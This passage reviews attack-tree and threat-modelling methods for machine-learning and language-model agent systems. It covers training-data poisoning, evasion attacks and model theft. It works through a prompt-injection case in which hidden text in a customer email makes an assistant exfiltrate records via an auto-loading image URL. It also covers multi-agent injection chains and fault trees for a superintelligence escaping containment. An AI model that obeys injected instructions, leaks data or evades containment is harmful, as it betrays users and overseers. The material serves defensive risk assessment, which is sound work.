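| Data management | Raw data | A supplier deliberately publishes a biased selection | Authenticity, confidentiality, availability, authorisation |
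| Model learning | Labelled examples | Someone changes enough labels to alter what the model learns | Authenticity, integrity |
| Model learning | Validation data, which helps decide when to stop training | One altered example ends the training too soon | Integrity, availability |
| Model tuning | Extra examples generated from the originals | An attacker hides harmful examples among them | Integrity, availability |
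| Maintenance | Test cases for the model in use | Someone alters them so that accuracy figures mislead | Integrity, confidentiality, availability |

Each property corresponds to one of the six STRIDE threats. For example, tampering violates integrity, and spoofing violates authenticity. The analyst can therefore use an asset's properties to identify a threat, then draw a tree of the ways to carry out that threat.

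Mauri and Damiani also redefine security properties for machine learning. A model is available only if its outputs are useful and clearly different from random noise, so a model that returns nonsense is unavailable even if its server runs perfectly. Training data is confidential if someone who observes the model learns no more about a record than if the developers had replaced that record with a random one. Some models, such as nearest-neighbour models, can't meet this condition because they answer by looking up the most similar training example, so anyone who receives the model also receives the data.

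*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) adds questions from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for finding how a product could fail. One question is how an asset could perform a function that nobody intended. For example, a model's internal numbers should only produce its answers, but an attacker could also use them to smuggle out information.

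### Tampering with a training stream

Mauri and Damiani apply their method to a European solar-energy company that predicts equipment failures. Cards at the power stations record measurements and sign them digitally. The company's own platform adds labels to the training data, then sends it to a separate platform that trains the model. Mauri and Damiani call their diagram of the tampering threat a threat tree, but it shows alternative ways to carry out an attack:

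- Tamper with the training stream (OR)
  - Add false measurements, with random or chosen labels
  - Flip the labels on genuine measurements

The analyst can delete the branch for false measurements, which would lack a card's signature, but has to keep the branch for flipped labels because the company adds the labels after the cards sign the measurements. An attacker could label a failing component's readings as normal without invalidating any signature.

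The company could sign the data again after labelling it, which would protect the labels on their way to the training platform but not from someone who had already broken into the company's own platform. A signature also shows only where a measurement came from. If someone interfered with a sensor, the card would sign the false reading, so the analyst should check who can reach the sensors before deleting the other branch.

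As this example shows, training data is both an asset and a way to attack another asset, because it determines how the model behaves. In ordinary software, by contrast, tampering with old sales records doesn't change the program that stores them. Mauri and Damiani point out that much of the training-data route may be outside a company's control, because developers routinely get data and pretrained models from other organisations.

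They rate the threats with DREAD, which scores five factors from 1 to 10 and takes the average:

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing a platform in the training stream | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering with the training stream | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Tampering with the trained model | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

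All three count as medium risks. The highest-rated threat is that someone with remote access to the platform could make the model run on a slower processor, which doesn't require any false data. This might double the model's response time, so its predictions would be out of date when they arrived.

These ratings have limited value for choosing defences. Mauri and Damiani note that DREAD can give inconsistent results because it depends on subjective judgement, and they use it only for a quick first assessment. They also rate each threat as a whole, not its leaves. Deleting the branch for false measurements therefore doesn't change the 4.4 rating, even though they say adding new data takes more effort than flipping labels. The separate rows also don't show that an attacker who succeeds at spoofing may then be able to tamper with the data.

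### Leaves that work some of the time

*Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi and Aoki, 2023) calculates probabilities for a tree of attacks on image classifiers. The attacker makes small changes to an image so that the model misclassifies it. In an experiment by a Tencent laboratory, three small marks on the road were enough to make a Tesla on Autopilot change into the opposing lane.

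Yamaguchi and Aoki separate the machine-learning steps from the conventional ones. To rate a method of altering images, they measure how often it fools the classifier, then multiply this error rate by a value for how easily an attacker could use the method. For the conventional steps, such as getting access to the model, they use ordinary probabilities. One branch of their worked example looks like this:

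- Fool the classifier by repeatedly querying it (AND): 0.45 × 0.05 = **0.0225**
  - Alter the image (OR): **0.45**
    - Use the Boundary Attack method: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
    - Use the SimpleBA method: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
  - Get access to the model: **0.05**

The 0.4 and 0.5 are error rates, and the 0.9 is the value for ease of use. The OR node takes the higher result because Yamaguchi and Aoki assume the attacker chooses the better method.

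An error rate of 0.5 means the method works on half of the images, not that every attempt has a 50% chance of working. It may always work on one photograph of a stop sign and never on another. An attacker who can choose the image may therefore do much better than the average, while one who needs to change a particular image may have no chance.

Yamaguchi and Aoki tested their approach on classifiers for road signs, chest X-rays and items of clothing, using 13 attack programs and 50 test images. With so few images, a measured error rate of 0.5 is consistent with a true rate between about 0.36 and 0.64. The probabilities for the conventional steps are even less certain, because Yamaguchi and Aoki assigned them values between 0.01 and 0.1 without measuring them. Raising one such step from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the whole route ten times as likely to succeed. A company wanting a better estimate should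 probably start by testing who can get access to the model.

Measuring the error rates was still useful because it showed that one defence raised the calculated probability of a successful attack. In **adversarial training**, developers train a model on altered images so that it learns to resist them. For the clothing classifier, this stopped most of the attacks that didn't rely on repeated queries. But it also raised the error rate for a query method that was part of the easiest route, and the calculated probability of a successful attack rose by about half, from 0.00105 to 0.00158. An analyst who marked adversarial training as a countermeasure to evasion without measuring error rates would have missed this.

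Limiting the number of queries worked much better, reducing the probability to 0.000028. However, this figure depends on how Yamaguchi and Aoki combine the routes. At the top of the tree, they take an average weighted by how often they expect attackers to use each route, rather than taking the best route. The weights stay the same when a defence blocks a route, as though those attackers would keep trying it instead of switching to another.

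The three routes in the worked example have probabilities of 0.0225 for querying the model, 0.0072 for an attacker with full knowledge of it, and 0.000216 for building a copy. With the weights that Yamaguchi and Aoki use for the clothing classifier (0.6, 0.1 and 0.3), the average is 0.0143. If a limit blocks the query route, the average falls by about 95%, to 0.0008. But an attacker who can use any route would switch to the next best one, so the probability would fall by only about two-thirds, from 0.0225 to 0.0072.

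### Stealing a model to fool it

An attacker who can't query a model freely may be able to build a copy to practise on. In the worked example, the attacker has to get access to the real model, find out enough about it to copy it, and collect public data to train the copy. These steps have probabilities of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.1, so the attacker completes all three with a probability of 0.0004. The best method of altering images has an error rate of 0.6 and an ease-of-use value of 0.9, which multiply to 0.54. Multiplying 0.0004 by 0.54 gives 0.000216 for the whole route.

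Attacking through a copy of the model takes fewer queries. In the worked example, the attacker needs 500 queries to learn about the model, compared with at least 700 to attack it directly. A limit of 600 queries would therefore block the direct attack but not the one that uses a copy. In the experiments on real classifiers, the easiest attack without inside knowledge also used a copy, and needed 10 queries for the X-ray system, 50 for the clothing system and 215 for the road signs. Blocking the X-ray attack would require a limit of nine queries, which might be impractical for a hospital that uses the model every day.

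A copy also lets the attacker discard failed images before the defender sees them. Images that fool a copy usually fool the original too, according to earlier research that Yamaguchi and Aoki cite, but this isn't certain. The analyst should therefore estimate how often images that fool the copy also fool the original.

Model theft can be a competitor's end goal. If an analyst draws separate trees for confidentiality and integrity, theft may be the root of the first and a step in the second. Looking only at the confidentiality tree will then lead the analyst to undervalue a defence against copying.

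Jaal (2024), in *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems*, draws attack trees for a medical system and concludes that attacks specific to AI require a conventional attack first. That is often true of poisoning, since outsiders can't usually edit a hospital's training data. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* makes the weaker claim that conventional attacks may come first in most campaigns, which seems more accurate. An attacker can put a sticker on a road sign, or query a public model through an ordinary customer account, without breaking into anything.

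### Rating attacks without a tree

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, rate attacks on machine learning without drawing a tree. FRAME is a largely automated method that starts from a fixed list of attacks and gives each one a score from 0 to 10. The score depends on three estimates:

- **Feasibility**: whether a particular attacker could carry out the attack on this system.
- **Success rate**: how often similar attacks worked in published experiments.
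- **Impact**: how much harm the attack would do to this system's owner.

The owner fills in a questionnaire about the system and one type of attacker, such as an employee or a customer. It covers, for example, whether the attacker can alter the training data and how much the model's outputs reveal. FRAME multiplies the answers relevant to each attack, so an attack with many difficult requirements gets a low feasibility score. It can also rule out an attack by giving it a zero, for example when the attack needs confidence scores but the model gives only a decision.

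FRAME then puts the feasibility values on a logarithmic scale and rescales them from 0 to 1. As Shapira and colleagues describe this step, the most feasible attack on any system gets a 1, however well protected it is. The scores can therefore help an owner decide what to deal with first, but they don't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable or which of two systems is safer.

A language model extracted the success rates from a collection of academic papers. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of the extracted records and rated their accuracy at 0.8 on average. If no experiment closely matches the system being assessed, FRAME uses less similar ones and gives them less weight. This may happen often for systems that process text, because 56% of the papers are about computer vision.

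Shapira and colleagues' main example is a shopping site that uses a model to rank product reviews. The attacker poses as a buyer and can submit reviews:

| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Submit many versions of a review and keep those that rank highly | 5.984 |
| Train a substitute model and use it to write reviews that rank highly | 5.593 |
| Submit reviews that slow the system down, using its response times as a guide | 2.849 |
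| Use a substitute model to write reviews that slow the system down | 2.737 |
| Copy the ranking model | 2.682 |

Copying the model ranks last, although Shapira and colleagues mention that an attacker could use the copy to develop further attacks. The list cannot show this connection. If the site made its model harder to copy, the score for copying would fall, but an analyst would need a tree to see whether this also blocked a route to false reviews. FRAME's users may therefore need a tree to choose a defence, even though FRAME can rank attacks without one.

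FRAME's treatment of adversarial training also shows why it is better to measure a defence on the actual system. Shapira and colleagues multiply the original score by the attack's success rate after training. With a success rate of 30%, the top score falls from 5.984 to 1.795. But the original score already includes a success rate, so the calculation counts success twice. If training left an attack's success rate unchanged at 60%, the score would still fall by 40%. The formula also can't show an increase like the one Yamaguchi and Aoki found, because multiplying by a success rate can't raise a score.

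In an evaluation on six real systems, three experts rated FRAME's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average, and the systems' developers agreed with its choice of the most serious attacks. These results are encouraging but weak evidence, because both groups saw FRAME's answers before judging them, and the experts discussed each case together. The evidence would be stronger if they had ranked the attacks themselves first, or if testers had tried the attacks. The experts suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring may detect one that needs many. Yamaguchi and Aoki's tree already calculates that number for each route.

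## Attack trees for applications and agents built on language models

An attacker who fools a language-model agent may get it to send emails, run commands or change a database, whereas fooling an image classifier produces a wrong label. The harm therefore depends heavily on what the agent has access to. Two methods use attack trees to assess this harm for a particular system. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies its method to a personal assistant, and *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies its method to a healthcare system. The two methods tend to favour different defences, partly because they calculate risk differently.

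### How MATRA works

MATRA (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment) adapts NIST's guide SP 800-30. The analyst first draws a **data flow diagram**, which shows the programs, data stores and outsiders that exchange data. It also marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of the system with different levels of trust. The analyst uses the diagram to list the assets and later to find possible attack routes.

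The analyst then picks the relevant threat sources, such as a customer or a competitor, and leaves out any that lack a motive or access. For each asset, the system's owner rates the damage from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Low means a quick recovery, Moderate means recovery takes effort and extra resources, and High means major disruption or large losses, possibly with no recovery. An asset, one of these properties and a specific harm together make an impact scenario, such as someone copying customers' personal data out of the database.

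Each impact scenario gets its own tree, with four levels:

- **Impact scenario**: the harm at the root
- **Objectives**: everything that has to happen for the harm to occur, such as taking control of the assistant and getting the data out
- **Techniques**: ways to achieve an objective, such as prompt injection
- **Routes**: a technique applied to one part of this system, such as hidden text in a support email

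The routes are the leaves, and the analyst rates each one twice. The first rating, capability fit, compares the attacker's ability with the skill that the route requires. It is High if the attacker has enough skill, Moderate if the attacker is one level short, and Low if the attacker is two levels short. The second is the chance that the route works despite the existing controls. A table combines them into a likelihood:

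| Capability fit | Low chance despite controls | Moderate chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Within each objective, the analyst takes the most likely route, because an attacker will choose the easiest. Across the objectives, the analyst takes the least likely one, because the attacker has to achieve them all:

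likelihood of the scenario = min (best route for objective 1, best route for objective 2, …)

The analyst counts Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3, then multiplies likelihood by impact. The possible results, from 1 to 9, are the same as in ETSI's final step, but the labels differ. In MATRA, 3 and 4 are moderate risks, 6 is high and 9 is very high.

### A customer's email

Van hamme and colleagues try the method on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and remember earlier conversations. In their scenario, a developer who runs a small online booking service gives OpenClaw instructions through the messaging app Telegram. OpenClaw also reads and answers customers' emails, and can query the database shared by the website, the payment program and the sales reports. The analysis covers seven assets and produces nine impact scenarios,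 eight of them with High impact.

In one scenario, a malicious customer with little technical ability wants other customers' records. The customer sends a support email with an attachment that contains instructions in invisible characters. When the assistant processes the email, the instructions tell it to look up the records and send them out. A simplified version of the tree looks like this:

- Copy other customers' records out of the company (AND)
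  - Take control of the assistant's behaviour (OR)
    - Hide instructions in a support email
  - Get the records out (OR)
    - Run a command that uploads them
    - Email them
    - Put them in the web address of an image
    - Put them in a link

The image route needs no click. The assistant's reply to the developer contains an image whose web address includes the stolen records. Telegram loads the image automatically, which sends the address to the attacker's server.

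One possible defence is a sandbox, an isolated environment that in this case has no network connection. It blocks the upload command, but the assistant's messaging tool runs outside it:

| Way out | Chance of success by default | With the network sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Upload command | High | Low |
| Email | High | High |
| Image that loads automatically | High | High |
| Link that the developer must click | Moderate | Moderate |

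By default, both objectives have a High likelihood and the impact is High, so the risk is 9. With the sandbox, the attacker can still use email or the image, so the risk stays at 9. To reduce it to 3, the developer also has to restrict whom the assistant can email and remove from its replies any web addresses that contain data. Doing only one of these would leave open a route with a High likelihood, and the risk would stay at 9.

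Taking control of the assistant remains highly likely in every version, because the assistant has to read customers' emails. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that developers should rely mainly on limiting what the assistant can do, since filters can make prompt injection less likely but can't eliminate it.

The fall in risk to 3 also depends on the skill ratings. In the combination table, a route with a High capability fit has at least a Moderate likelihood, however good the control. If any way out needed no more skill than the customer has, the risk would fall only to 6.

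A score based on the easiest route does not improve when the sandbox is added, even though the sandbox closes one of the four ways out. Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at the full attack surface, meaning every route that could work. A developer would then see that the sandbox leaves fewer routes to close.

### Harm without an attacker

In another scenario, which involves no attacker, the developer asks the assistant to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The assistant writes a database command that doesn't check whether a booking is unpaid, so it cancels every booking of that age. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment program tries to refund completed transactions, and the sales reports are wrong.

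The tree has the same shape as before. One condition is that the assistant writes a wrong command, which Van hamme and colleagues rate as Moderate. The other is that the command changes the data, which is High because the assistant has full access. The lower rating, Moderate, combines with a High impact to give a risk of 6. If the developer gives the assistant a read-only database account, the second condition falls to Low and the risk to 3.

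That account would also stop the assistant from cancelling the bookings correctly. As an alternative, Van hamme and colleagues suggest holding each change until a person confirms it. The assistant could then still do the job, but the developer would have to notice the missing condition.

The risk score of 6 depends on two choices. First, MATRA gives each scenario the highest impact from any threat source. The impact here is High because deliberate damage to the database is rated High, although the owner's assessment rates accidental damage as Moderate. With a Moderate impact, the risk would be 4 by default and 2 with the read-only account. Second, a separate rule caps the likelihood at the chance of a mistake, so the likelihood stays Moderate even without any controls. The combination table would have made the likelihood High and the risk 9.

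The likelihood of an accident also depends on how often people use the assistant. If one request in 1,000 led to a damaging command, and the assistant handled 20 requests a day, the chance of at least one such command in 250 working days would be about 99%. An analyst should therefore decide what period a likelihood covers before rating an accident.

ETSI's concept of a threat agent fits this kind of harm poorly. The assistant meets the definition because it can act adversely on an asset, but no one wants the result. The attack-potential score measures how much effort an attacker needs, so a mistake would score 0 points and count as Basic. Even with a Negligible threat level, ETSI's tables would give a likelihood of 2 and, at impact 3, a critical risk of 6. The risk rating would be the same whether the assistant made such mistakes daily or once in ten years.

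MATRA adopts NIST's broader term "threat source", which includes accidents. The root of a MATRA tree is therefore a harm instead of an attacker's goal, which makes the accidental branches closer to a fault tree. Including accidents affects the choice of defences, because better logins and the threat of prosecution do not prevent mistaken commands, whereas tighter permissions help against both mistakes and attacks. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, takes a similar view in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which covers damaging actions by assistants with too much power "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction".

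Permissions still have to be chosen for the specific harm they are meant to prevent. In a third scenario, a competitor plants an instruction on a web page that the developer asks the assistant to research. The assistant then runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. With 100,000 bookings, that makes 10 billion pairs, enough to stop the database from serving customers. A read-only account wouldn't help, because the query only reads. Limits on the time, cost and number of queries reduce this risk from 9 to 3, but they wouldn't stop the mistaken cancellation.

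### Catalogues of attacks

An analyst using MATRA finds techniques for the tree by comparing the data flow diagram with public catalogues of attacks on AI. One is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) updated in August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the list begins with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency.

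The ten OWASP entries belong in different places in an attack tree. Prompt injection is a technique, so it goes near the leaves. Disclosure of sensitive information is a harm and would usually be the root. Excessive agency is a weakness that makes some routes possible, not a step in an attack. An analyst who made all ten entries leaves would mix causes with results. OWASP (2025) also has a separate list for agents, in which one entry can lead to another. In an example from TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, an attacker changes an agent's goal, the agent misuses a tool, and other failures follow.

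A threat's rank is also a poor substitute for its likelihood. Prompt injection comes first on the 2026 list, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but it means the booking service cannot use either the rank or the number of incidents to estimate how likely an attack on its own assistant is.

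MITRE ATLAS, a more detailed catalogue from the American research organisation MITRE, sorts techniques by the attacker's purpose at each stage, such as gaining access to a system or extracting data. MITRE (2026) used it to analyse four attacks on OpenClaw that researchers had demonstrated or reported. In one, hidden instructions in a web page caused the assistant to run a program. The program then added further instructions to the assistant's future prompts, which let the attacker keep controlling the assistant from a remote server.

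In the investigation, MITRE identified seven new techniques and recorded whether each had been used in practice or only demonstrated. MITRE suggests this maturity as a rough guide to likelihood, which makes ATLAS more helpful than a ranked list for rating an attack tree's leaves. MITRE also drew the attacks as a graph to find the techniques they share. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques". A defence against one of them can block several attacks.

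OpenClaw's developers also sort threats by ATLAS's categories. Their *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* rates 13 threats individually and lists three chains of attack. In one, which is close to the malicious customer's attack, the attacker puts instructions on a web page, the assistant follows them, and data leaves the system. The chains themselves aren't rated, so a reader can't see how much a defence at one step would help. The document also covers only deliberate attacks, so it has no entry for the mistaken cancellation. It describes the sandbox as on by default, whereas Van hamme and colleagues treat it as off by default, but the customer's attack has a risk of 9 either way.

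Even a detailed threat catalogue such as ATLAS has gaps. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, collected 93 threats from ATLAS, from a database of AI incidents and from published research, and found several that ATLAS lacked. These include ways to steal a commercial model through its public interface. Matching a system to a catalogue can also go wrong. *ThreatForest* (2026) presents software that reads a program's source code, draws attack trees and links them to catalogue entries. In tests on seven systems, the linking step limited the software's accuracy most.

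### Where MATRA's ratings are weak

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that experts assign the likelihoods by judgement. They use only three levels so that nobody mistakes the ratings for precise measurements, and they record a rating for every node so that others can check it. They suggest using test results to improve the ratings.

Some results exist, but they don't transfer easily from one model to another. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) ran 205 attack tests on OpenClaw with each of two language models. With Kimi K2.5, attacks succeeded more often in more categories than with GPT-5.4 mini. A developer who switches models may therefore need new ratings for the same tree.

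There is less evidence about defences. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard. Researchers had directly assessed only 278 of them, and the safeguard gave strong protection in 32. A developer who rates a control as effective may have no direct test to support the rating.

A real but small improvement may also not show up on a three-level rating scale. In *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, Karagjaur (2025) tested prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. The prompts produced harmful output 78% of the time without a safety measure and 70% with it. An analyst would probably rate both as High. That rating seems fair for deciding whether to rely on the measure, though the test covered only one model and didn't involve instructions hidden in emails.

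Van hamme and colleagues warn that MATRA's rule for combining ratings may underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact. An attacker who tries three independent routes, each with a 40% chance of success, succeeds 78% of the time, but MATRA would rate the objective as though only one route existed. Across objectives, the rule can overestimate the risk. For two independent objectives with a 50% chance each, it gives a 50% chance of achieving both instead of 25%.

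However, the rule is easy to apply, and a step that serves two objectives doesn't distort the result, which is also true of minimum skill.

### A healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi analyse an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians and looks up health records. A program called an orchestrator splits each request into tasks and passes them to the language model and to outside tools, such as a translator. Nagaraja and Bahsi draw an attack-defence tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and making the records unavailable.

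They divide each path into preconditions, which the attacker must meet before the main attack is possible, and execution. An ordered AND node joins the two. For prompt injection, the attacker first needs a way to put text in front of the model, for example by taking over a clinician's computer, and the execution is the injection itself. They assign impact only to the root, so a stolen login that contributes to two goals has the same difficulty in both trees, and the analyst doesn't count its consequences at every step.

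Defences can attach to either part. Multi-factor login makes a precondition harder, while a filter on the model's input makes the execution harder.

To score a leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a similar flaw in CVE, a public list of known software vulnerabilities. They reuse its CVSS exploitability values, the same four that the car standard multiplies. Higher scores mean easier attacks, up to a maximum of 3.89. As in MATRA, they take the highest score at an OR node and the lowest at an AND node. These are their scores for the preconditions of prompt injection, before and after adding a defence:

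| How the attacker reaches the model's input | Before | Defence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a user's computer | 3.89 | Tie sessions to known devices | 1.62 |
| Steal a user's login | 2.84 | Multi-factor login and short sessions | 0.71 |
| Misuse an authorised account | 2.84 | Restrict what accounts can do | 1.23 |
| Intercept the connection | 2.22 | Stricter encryption checks | 1.62 |
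| Steal a key to the system's interface | 2.07 | Limit what each key allows | 0.90 |

Before the defences are added, the easiest precondition and the injection both score 3.89, so the path also scores 3.89. Adding the impact score of 3.60 and rounding up gives an overall score of 7.5 out of 10.

Nagaraja and Bahsi then compare four sets of defences:

| Defences | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Overall |
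|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Protect users' computers only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Protect all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Filter the model's input only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Protect all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Protecting users' computers helps only a little because the attacker can steal a login instead. Human approval of important actions doesn't improve the overall score, since the preconditions already limit the path's score to 1.62. It is also the most expensive defence on the paper's cost scale of 1 to 4, though the paper still makes a case for it as a last safeguard. For attacks on the orchestrator, execution controls alone lower the score from 7.5 to 5.3.

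The execution score falls from 3.89 to 2.22 when a hospital protects all five ways in, even though the injection itself is unchanged. This is because Nagaraja and Bahsi have an unusual rule of treating the execution as complex if at least half of the preconditions are complex. They reason that an attacker who got in with difficulty has less freedom afterwards.

But the rule can lower a hospital's score when an analyst finds more ways to attack it. Before the defences are applied, four of the five preconditions are simple and one is complex. If an analyst discovered three more complex ways in, there would be four of each. The execution score would drop to 2.22 and the overall score would fall from 7.5 to 5.9, although the attacker could still use all the original routes. It would be safer to base the execution's complexity on the precondition that the attacker is most likely to use.

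Before defences are added, the scores also do little to distinguish the attacks. Of the 15 branches in the three trees, 13 have an overall score of 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that most of these attacks work over a network, are simple, and require neither an account nor help from a user. They also rate one impact as High for every goal. They consider the change in score after adding a defence more informative than the score itself, and the tree's branches a better guide to what needs fixing.

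Ratings that reuse scores from CVE are easier to trace than ratings based on judgement alone, but a score for a flaw in one product may not fit a different system. Nagaraja and Bahsi use CVSS 3.1, which has no way to represent some problems of language models, such as agents that call each other in an endless loop. They have to approximate these problems, which makes different attacks look more alike than they are.

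### Choosing between the two methods

The methods differ most in how they treat defences that limit the damage. Nagaraja and Bahsi mention such defences, including narrower access to data, but keep the impact fixed when they compare options. Their simplified tree for leaking health records ends with the injection and has no separate step for getting the records out, so an analyst would have no step to which to attach a limit on whom the assistant can email.

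For example, anyone can send the malicious customer's email, so it would get the maximum exploitability of 3.89 and an overall score of 7.5 under the healthcare method. If an analyst counted the email restriction and the cleaning of replies as making the execution more complex, the score would fall to 5.9. In MATRA, the same two defences, together with the sandbox, reduce the risk from 9 to 3. The scales aren't comparable, but a developer who saw only the healthcare result might reasonably spend the money on input filters instead.

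The healthcare method is better at showing the conventional attacks that come before an injection. This matters for a hospital whose assistant accepts questions only from people with accounts, since stronger logins would keep many outsiders away from the model. It matters less for the booking service, where a customer can reach the assistant by writing to the support address. Differences between the systems therefore explain some of the disagreement about which defences work best.

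An analyst could combine the two methods by placing the healthcare method's preconditions under MATRA's first objective, taking control of the assistant. The tree would then cover how the attacker gets in, how the model goes wrong and how the harm leaves the system. The healthcare method's cost levels would also be useful, because MATRA has no step for comparing the costs of defences.

### Several agents

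Van hamme and colleagues have tried MATRA only on a single agent, and expect that it may need extensions to show how an attack spreads between agents. An example in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) has a research agent that searches the web and writes reports, and a trading agent that reads them and can buy shares. The attack has two steps, in order:

- Make the trading agent place an order (ordered AND)
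  - Plant text on a web page that makes the research agent copy an instruction into its report
  - Have the trading agent follow the instruction in the report

Estimating the tree's values is harder than drawing it. *Breaking Agent Backbones* models the two steps separately and joins them if each has a successful attack. But the attacker needs one piece of text that works on both steps, and the research agent may leave an instruction that fools the trading agent out of its report. Testing the whole chain would give a better value than multiplying two separate success rates.

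Checking each agent separately can miss an attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one agent seems to be handling routine support tickets and another routine refunds, but what passes between them causes harm. A tree whose leaves each describe one agent's behaviour could omit this, so the analyst should also ask what each message between agents can cause.

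The closest existing methods for such systems use graphs. *ATAG* (2025) builds attack graphs for applications with several agents, multiplies the risk scores along each path and ranks the paths by the result. A path with three steps that each score 0.5 would score 0.125, whereas a rule like MATRA's would give 0.5. Multiplication makes long paths look safer, but the same text may manipulate every agent that runs on the same language model.

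*Recursive Governance* (2026) also uses a graph, in which an agent's risk score rises if another agent that supplies its input has failed a test. The basic model doesn't allow loops and has to handle them as exceptions. This is a significant restriction because agents often send work back and forth, for example when one writes a program and another returns it with corrections.

*SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, recommends following an attack from its entry point to its final effect on the whole system. It also cautions that a weakness shown in a controlled test may not be common in systems in use. In the trading example, a full test would have to begin with the web page and end with an order, in a copy of the system with the same permissions as the real one.

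## Trees for catastrophic misuse and loss of control

The developer of a general-purpose model can't list everyone who will use it or what they will use it for, whereas a company with one assistant can list everything the assistant has access to. The model may also harm people who have never heard of it. An analyst who draws a tree for such a model has to decide which harm to put at the top, how much detail to include and where to get the values.

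### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, made an early attempt. A **superintelligence** is an AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed" AI that can improve its own hardware or software, and each version builds a more intelligent one until the result can dominate humanity. The top of their fault tree looks like this:

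- A superintelligence causes a global catastrophe (AND)
  - It gains a decisive advantage over humanity (AND)
    - Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence
    - People build a seed AI
    - Containment fails
  - It acts unsafely (AND)
    - Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
    - It doesn't make its own goals safe
    - Nothing deters it

Barrett and Baum wanted to show what could happen, where the main uncertainties are, which early events to watch for and what might reduce the risk. They attach possible interventions to the nodes, such as boards that review risky research, which might stop some projects from building a seed AI. Each node is either true or false rather than having a probability, because they considered the probabilities too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

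Some of the gates are uncertain too. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, but they label the gate "AND/OR?" because they don't know whether one would be enough or all four are necessary. If each measure has an independent 30% chance of failing and any one is enough, the probability of overall failure is 0.8%, because all four have to fail. If all four are necessary, it is 76%. Better estimates for the leaves would not show which figure is right. Barrett and Baum suggest calculating the result for every combination of gates, perhaps with a probability for each. Equal weights would give 38% here, which is far from both figures.

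A tree also makes mistakes in the logic easier to find. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they write that both have to fail. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the probability that containment fails is 75% under the first version and 25% under the second.

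### Why one misuse model rejects attack trees

Misuse is easier to estimate than a superintelligence catastrophe because people already commit cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much AI adds to the annual economic harm from nine kinds of attack. They consider attack trees and reject them for three reasons:

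- A tree for one "typical" network can't show how AI affects attacks on the many different networks in the same class.
- Little data exists about specific network setups.
- Experts may be unable to supply all the estimates that a tree needs, including how each step depends on the others.

They use MITRE ATT&CK instead, a catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. It groups attackers' methods under 14 tactics, such as getting into a network (initial access), moving between its machines (lateral movement) and taking data out (exfiltration). Murray and colleagues select the tactics that each kind of attack needs, and assume that the attacker must succeed at all of them. They multiply the probabilities to get the chance that an attack succeeds, then calculate the harm:

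expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack tree for one company would normally cover only the chance of success. Suppose 100 criminals each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected harm to society is $50 million a year. If AI doubles the number of criminals and raises the success rate to 7.5% and the damage per success to $1.2 million, the expected harm more than triples to $180 million a year, but the company's tree would show only the 50% increase in the chance of success.

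To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked experts what attackers could do with a model that solves security tasks of a given difficulty. For ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, or 50 estimates in total. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a low value, a high value and a level of confidence. Nine of the 43 invited experts took part, and they gave their estimates in two rounds. For the other eight kinds of attack, a language model simulated the experts.

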